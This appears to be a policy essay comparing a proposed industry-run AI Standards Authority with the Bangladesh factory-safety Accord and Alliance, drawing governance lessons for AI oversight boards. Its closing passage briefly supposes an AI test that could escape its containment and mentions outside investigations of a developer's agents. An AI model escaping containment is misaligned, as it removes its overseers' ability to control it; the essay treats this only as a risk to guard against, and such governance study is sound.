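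The Authority could also be captured through its staff. An evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic may hesitate to fail its model. A cooling-off period would stop people from moving directly between the Authority and a developer. But much of the expertise is already inside the companies, so a long ban would make recruitment very hard. A reasonable compromise would be a paid year for people who make final decisions and a shorter period for junior engineers. Anyone who joins from a developer should also have to sell their shares in it.

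Mehta would let technical staff from the labs serve in rotation on the groups that respond to dangerous findings, alongside government evaluators, academics and nonprofit staff. Recusal rules would require lab staff to withdraw from some cases, and the groups would be independent of the labs whose reports they receive. The Authority could do the same, but with only three members, lab staff would have no cases to judge if they had to withdraw from those involving competitors as well as their own lab.

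When it certifies auditors, the Authority will also need a way to distinguish a thorough test from a superficial one. Mehta proposes multiplying each evaluator's hours by a weight for independence and another for access, then adding up the results:

weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

His example weights for access range from 0.2 for using a model only through an ordinary interface to 1.0 for full access to its internals. A fully independent team that spent 1,000 hours with the ordinary interface would score 200, while one that spent 300 hours with full access would score 300. If the second team depended on the developer for money and got an independence weight of 0.5, its score would fall to 150. These weights are only placeholders, and more hours don't prove that a model is safe. But publishing such a score would discourage a developer from advertising a long audit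 with poor access.

The Council on Foreign Relations warns that if the Authority held early versions of every leading model, it would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A single break-in could expose all the companies' models. The Authority could avoid keeping them all in one place by testing each model inside its developer's own systems, but it would have to check that the developer wasn't interfering with the tests.

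### The companies' case and their critics

The best argument for a private body is that the US government has not produced a public equivalent. According to ETV Bharat, industry insiders complain that the existing federal evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lacks the expertise and funding to examine the most advanced models. A private body could pay competitive salaries and update its tests every few months. If Congress later passed a law, the Authority could supply working tests and trained staff.

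Independence from the president could also be an advantage. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator under White House control. The sudden end of the two Homeland Security boards supports this argument. But a body can be independent of the president and still depend on the companies. FINRA partly avoids both problems because the SEC supervises it under a law that the president can't repeal alone.

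Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised it that month. Mark Zuckerberg rejects even industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Meta thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. If Meta stays out, the Authority will have no power over one of the largest American developers.

Smaller developers fear that their biggest competitors will write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but disputes who should write them and whose interests they should protect. Hassabis's plan to exempt models below the frontier would protect most start-ups at first. But a small company that caught up would have to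 meet standards it had no part in writing, with less money than its larger competitors.

Civil society has more reason to worry about which harms the Authority will study. The Council on Foreign Relations predicts that the public won't trust a body that measures only the harms that companies and security agencies fear, while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality. It also expects America's allies to be reluctant to accept international standards from an industry-funded American body.

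The Authority's founders may also use standards from other bodies. OpenAI supports the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications that outside assessors can use to check AI systems, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The Frontier Model Forum already publishes best practices. If these bodies set different standards for the same test, a developer could choose the easiest standard and still describe its model as independently assessed.

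The founders could meet some of these objections by copying a part of FINRA's system that doesn't require legislation. Before adopting a standard, the Authority could publish a draft, invite public comment, and explain in writing why it accepted or rejected the main objections. Cohere or a rights group could then show where the founders had ignored it, and Congress would have a record to consult if it later decided to put a public agency in charge.

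## The two factory safety bodies in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The bank and shops on the lower floors closed the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited two of its factories shortly before, as Donaghey and Reinecke (2017) recount in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*.

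Within three months of the Rana Plaza collapse, international clothing brands had set up two bodies to make Bangladesh's garment factories safer. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, signed in May 2013, was a contract between brands and trade unions. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, led by Gap and Walmart, followed in July. They did the same job in the same industry at the same time, so their designs are easier to compare than those of the AI boards. Neither was fully joint, because the Bangladeshi government had no seat on either board and only the Accord gave unions a vote.

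### Who ran each body

Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), companies and unions each chose up to three members of a steering committee. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, provided a neutral chair. If the members couldn't agree, they decided by majority vote, so neither side could win alone when all the seats were filled. Four labour rights groups signed as witnesses and had no vote. Factory owners had no seat on the committee, which made it harder for them to obstruct the work.

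The Alliance's board had four brand representatives, three outside experts and an independent chair. The president of the Bangladeshi factory owners' association also sat on it until he resigned in July 2015. Unions could only advise, through a separate labour committee.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200 brands from 20 countries | 29 brands, all but one North American |
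| Binding promises | Five years' membership, fees, steady orders for two years, and arbitration | At least two years' membership and fees |
| Highest fee per company | $500,000 a year | $1 million a year |
| Factories in October 2016 | 1,646 | 770, about half of them shared with the Accord |

Brands were much less willing to bind themselves before the disaster. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, one of the Accord's witnesses, Gap helped write an earlier agreement but refused to sign it, and announced its own programme in October 2012. The earlier agreement needed at least four companies and never got them. After the collapse, 40 brands initially signed the Accord, and 220 had joined by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

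### Inspections, repairs and penalties

The Accord's chief inspector could not work for a brand, union or factory. The steering committee appointed the inspector but could not interfere with inspections or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The inspector had to send a report to the factory's managers, its workers' representatives and the brands within two weeks, and publish it within six. Brands could contribute their own inspections, but the inspector's staff had to visit every factory at least once.

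The Alliance also used specialists to check buildings, wiring and fire safety, and published their reports online. The first inspections covered 1,454 Accord factories and 662 Alliance factories. The Accord referred 34 of its factories (2.3 per cent) to a government review panel because they might pose an immediate threat to life, and the Alliance referred 26 (3.9 per cent). Sixteen Accord factories and eight Alliance factories closed as a result, including four that belonged to both.

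Only the government could legally close a factory, but both bodies could stop their members from buying there. By September 2016, the Accord had cut off 41 factories and the Alliance had suspended 97. That was about 2.5 per cent of the factories the Accord covered that autumn and 13 per cent of those the Alliance covered, so the Alliance, the voluntary body, used its strongest penalty about five times as often. The Alliance may have been stricter, or the Accord may have done more to keep slow factories in the programme until they finished their repairs. A suspended factory could also keep working for other customers without making the repairs.

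Many factories needed help to pay for repairs. Accord brands had to negotiate prices that made the repairs affordable, or help in other ways, such as loans or direct payments. They also promised to maintain their orders for two years, so that owners would have income to pay for safety improvements. The promise applied only while the business remained "commercially viable" for the brand, which gave brands some room to make excuses for cutting orders. Alliance brands made no promise about orders. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*, the Accord launched a direct financial support programme as it entered its fifth year. This suggests that the negotiated prices had not been enough for every factory.

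The Alliance got money to workers faster after their factories closed. It paid them up to two months' wages from a central fund, often within days, and expected the employer to pay another two. The Accord entitled workers to four months' pay after a permanent closure, but unions had to negotiate payment with the employer. Eight Accord factories had closed permanently when Donaghey and Reinecke wrote. Workers at one had received the full amount, those at three had received two or three months' pay, and the other four cases were unresolved. Some of the Accord's union signatories preferred the Alliance's speed.

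The two bodies' complaint systems involved a similar trade-off. The Alliance's telephone helpline took 98,580 calls between July 2014 and October 2016, about a fifth of them about safety. The Accord had received only 67 formal complaints by then, but it could take a worker's side against a factory. When Dress and Dismatic forced out nine workers after union members reported that its building was overloaded, the Accord told the factory to reinstate them with back pay or lose its Accord customers, and the factory complied. At BEO Apparel, managers refused a similar order. Attackers beat union members with iron bars during a visit by Accord negotiators, and the owner closed the factory.

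### Factories that supplied both

The two bodies agreed on common inspection standards, based on Bangladesh's building code, and a common report format. They also accepted each other's inspections of shared factories, an arrangement the ILO helped them negotiate. This spared factory owners conflicting demands from two sets of engineers, for example over fire doors.

The two bodies mostly covered different factories, which limited duplicate checking. About 385 of the roughly 2,030 factories they covered, or 19 per cent, belonged to both, and even there one body could rely on the other's inspection. Many factories belonged to neither. NYU Stern (2017) found that the two programmes covered only about 63 per cent of workers in Bangladesh's export garment factories.

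Their rules on retaliation continued to differ. A factory that punished workers for raising safety concerns lost all its Accord customers, while each Alliance brand could decide whether to keep buying. A factory that supplied both groups could therefore lose its Accord customers but keep Alliance ones. Brands could choose the more lenient body, but factories couldn't, because their oversight depended on which brands bought their clothes. Several American brands founded the Alliance after critics attacked them for refusing to sign the legally binding Accord.

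Donaghey and Reinecke argue that the two bodies pushed each other to improve, although forum shopping of this kind usually weakens oversight. After students in the US protested that the Alliance had no worker representatives, it set up its labour committee. Nine months after the Alliance began, it added a rule against reprisals at the committee's request. The Accord, which Bangladeshi critics accused of shutting out employers, started meeting the factory owners' association twice a year.

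The argument is plausible, although nobody can know what the Alliance would have done without a rival. It also depends on one of the two bodies starting with high standards and on outsiders paying attention. Two weak bodies that nobody was watching could just as easily have competed to be the cheapest.

### The arbitration cases against two brands

The Accord's unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result. IndustriALL and UNI, the two global union federations that signed the Accord, brought cases against two brands in 2016. They alleged that the brands had neither made their suppliers complete repairs on time nor negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*.

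According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear the claims, and it planned a hearing for March 2018. One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, so the tribunal never decided whether either had broken the contract.

The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work on supply chains, IndustriALL reports. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory. The amount of the first settlement is not public. LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018) reports that the two settlements covered more than 200 factories. IndustriALL (2018) reported that both brands had met their terms by July 2018, and that UNI's general secretary said the cases proved the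 Accord could hold companies accountable.

She had an interest in saying so, but in both cases a member with much less money made a company answer a formal claim and pay to settle it. Most of the AI boards give their members no way to do this. The tribunal weakened the deterrent, though, by keeping the brands' names secret. Their customers couldn't react, and other brands couldn't easily tell how bad a company's record had to be before the unions sued. Each case also took more than a year to settle, which could leave workers exposed to hazards such as faulty wiring in the meantime.

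### What the repair figures can show

The Alliance closed in December 2018, and its brands planned to hire a local company to monitor their factories. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2019), the Alliance's final report said that its factories had corrected 93 per cent of faults, that 428 had finished all their repairs, and that the Alliance had removed 178 for lack of progress. Fibre2Fashion's *93% remediation in Alliance-affiliated factories complete* reports that the Alliance had trained nearly 1.6 million workers and had safety committees running in 181 factories. The Clean Clothes Campaign reports that the Accord found more than 100,000 hazards, that factories had fixed 89 per cent of them, and that more than 1.7 million workers had taken part in its training.

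The four-point difference doesn't show that the Alliance worked better. Each figure comes from supporters of the programme it describes, and the programmes covered different factories. Expelling slow factories can also raise a repair rate without making any factory safer. If ten factories have 100 faults each, nine of them fix 95 and the tenth fixes 10, the overall rate is 86.5 per cent. If the body then expels the tenth factory and stops counting it, the rate rises to 95 per cent, but that factory still has 90 faults. The Alliance expelled a larger share of its factories, so expulsions could explain some or all of the gap.

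Donaghey and Reinecke think the best sign of success is that Bangladesh's garment factories had no other major industrial accident between Rana Plaza and the time they wrote. That is encouraging, especially since a fire at the Tazreen factory had killed 112 workers five months before the collapse. But disasters on this scale are rare enough that a few years without one can't establish how many each body prevented. The record also covers the whole industry, so it isn't evidence that one body did better than the other.

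They conclude that the company-led approach solved problems faster and that the Accord did more to help workers defend themselves in the long run. They base this on 69 interviews between 2013 and 2015 and on visits to four factories. Their evidence on speed is good, but the long-run claim was partly a prediction, and they chose to focus on compensation and workers' voice, two areas where they expected the designs to differ. Later events count in favour of the claim, since the Accord's brands and unions agreed on a successor that took effect in May 2018 and kept arbitration, whereas the Alliance shut down.

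The comparison can't isolate the effect of giving unions equal votes, because the Accord also had binding contracts, promises about orders, many more members, and brands from countries where unions may have more influence. Any of these could have produced the differences. The union members also weren't especially representative, since only 65 of about 1,500 Accord factories had a registered union at the time of the disaster. The Loop's *What can we make of transnational industrial democracy*, by researchers who have followed the Accord since 2013, still treats it as an experiment.

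### MSI Integrity's review of 40 initiatives

MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that began as a project at Harvard Law School, published a much larger comparison, *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, in 2020. It covers 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies, civil society and sometimes governments set international standards that affect human rights. They include Fairtrade International, the Forest Stewardship Council and the Global Network Initiative, which deals with online censorship and surveillance. The report does not cover the Accord or the Alliance.

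MSI Integrity drew on a decade of work, including hundreds of interviews and more than 1,500 pages of the initiatives' rules, and invited all 40 initiatives to check the data about themselves. Among those that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98 per cent included both companies and civil society, and 40 per cent included governments. Only 13 per cent included the people the standards were supposed to protect, such as farm workers, and those people never held a majority.

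Enforcement was weak too. Almost a third of the initiatives had no way for people to file complaints. Eighteen could discipline members, but only 11 of those published a list of the members they had suspended or expelled. Most didn't require unannounced audits. Social Accountability International certified a garment factory in Pakistan as safe three weeks before a fire there killed nearly 300 workers.

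MSI Integrity concludes that multi-stakeholder initiatives have failed to protect human rights, though they can help companies and critics learn and build trust. It wants governments to regulate companies directly. It also thinks private schemes might work if workers design them and can legally enforce the standards. The Accord fits that description better than the Alliance does.

Bennett Freeman, who helped found or run four of the initiatives, replied on the blog of the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic that it was too early to give up on them. He argues that they were supposed to supplement governments, and that it is very hard to prove that something prevented an abuse. But he accepts many of the criticisms, including that the lack of trade unions on the Fair Labor Association's board hurt the organization. ISEAL's *Response to MSI Integrity report*, written on behalf of sustainability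 standards bodies, welcomes the research but says it could have done more to distinguish between initiatives. ISEAL also says that such schemes can prevent the worst practices, and points to a website with more than 700 studies of them.

Freeman is right that missing evidence of benefits isn't proof of failure, and the review has no comparison group of similar industries without an initiative. Its findings about seats and rules are stronger than its conclusion about results, because anyone can check them against the initiatives' own documents. They also matter most for AI boards, because a rights group often has to represent people who have no seat.

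### What AI boards could copy

The Accord had two separate sources of power. Brands had power over factories because they could take their orders elsewhere, and unions had power over brands because the brands had signed a contract. The brands' power over factories would be hard to reproduce for AI. Bangladesh had at least 4,500 registered garment factories, so a brand could drop one and find another. A bank that stops buying from a frontier AI developer has only a few alternatives, and they may have failed the same inspection.

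Large customers could still have some influence if they acted together. If enough banks, hospitals and governments bought only from developers that accepted outside inspections, developers that left an oversight body would lose sales, which would help with the main weakness of the planned Standards Authority. Cloud providers could refuse to run a model that failed inspection, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell AI, so they would be enforcing the rules against their competitors and sometimes against companies they have invested in.

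The unions' contract with the brands is easier to copy. A developer could sign an agreement that lets a civil society member take it to arbitration for skipping a review or withholding test results. The arbitration would need to be much faster, perhaps with an emergency arbitrator who could rule within days, before a release made the dispute pointless. Rights groups would also need funding for lawyers, because few could afford a case lasting more than a year.

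The Accord's use of independent inspectors would also work for frontier AI. When METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI's agents, OpenAI chose the dates and could redact their report. Under rules like the Accord's, the board would appoint the investigator, every developer would contribute to the cost, and a summary would be published by a fixed date. Details that could help hackers would have to stay private, which is rarely necessary for factory hazards such as blocked fire exits.

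The main difficulty would be persuading developers to sign such a contract. Most brands accepted binding rules only after more than 1,100 people had died, and some of the largest refused even then. Developers have so far preferred promises they can withdraw, as in the White House accord.

It would also be harder to decide who should take the unions' place. Garment workers were the people in danger, and at least some of them had unions to speak for them, but a dangerous AI model could harm people anywhere. Developers' employees could fill one or two seats, since they are often the first to notice a problem. They would need the protection that the Accord gave factory workers, who could refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe. Employees of an AI company would need an equivalent right to refuse to run a test that they reasonably believed could escape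 its containment.
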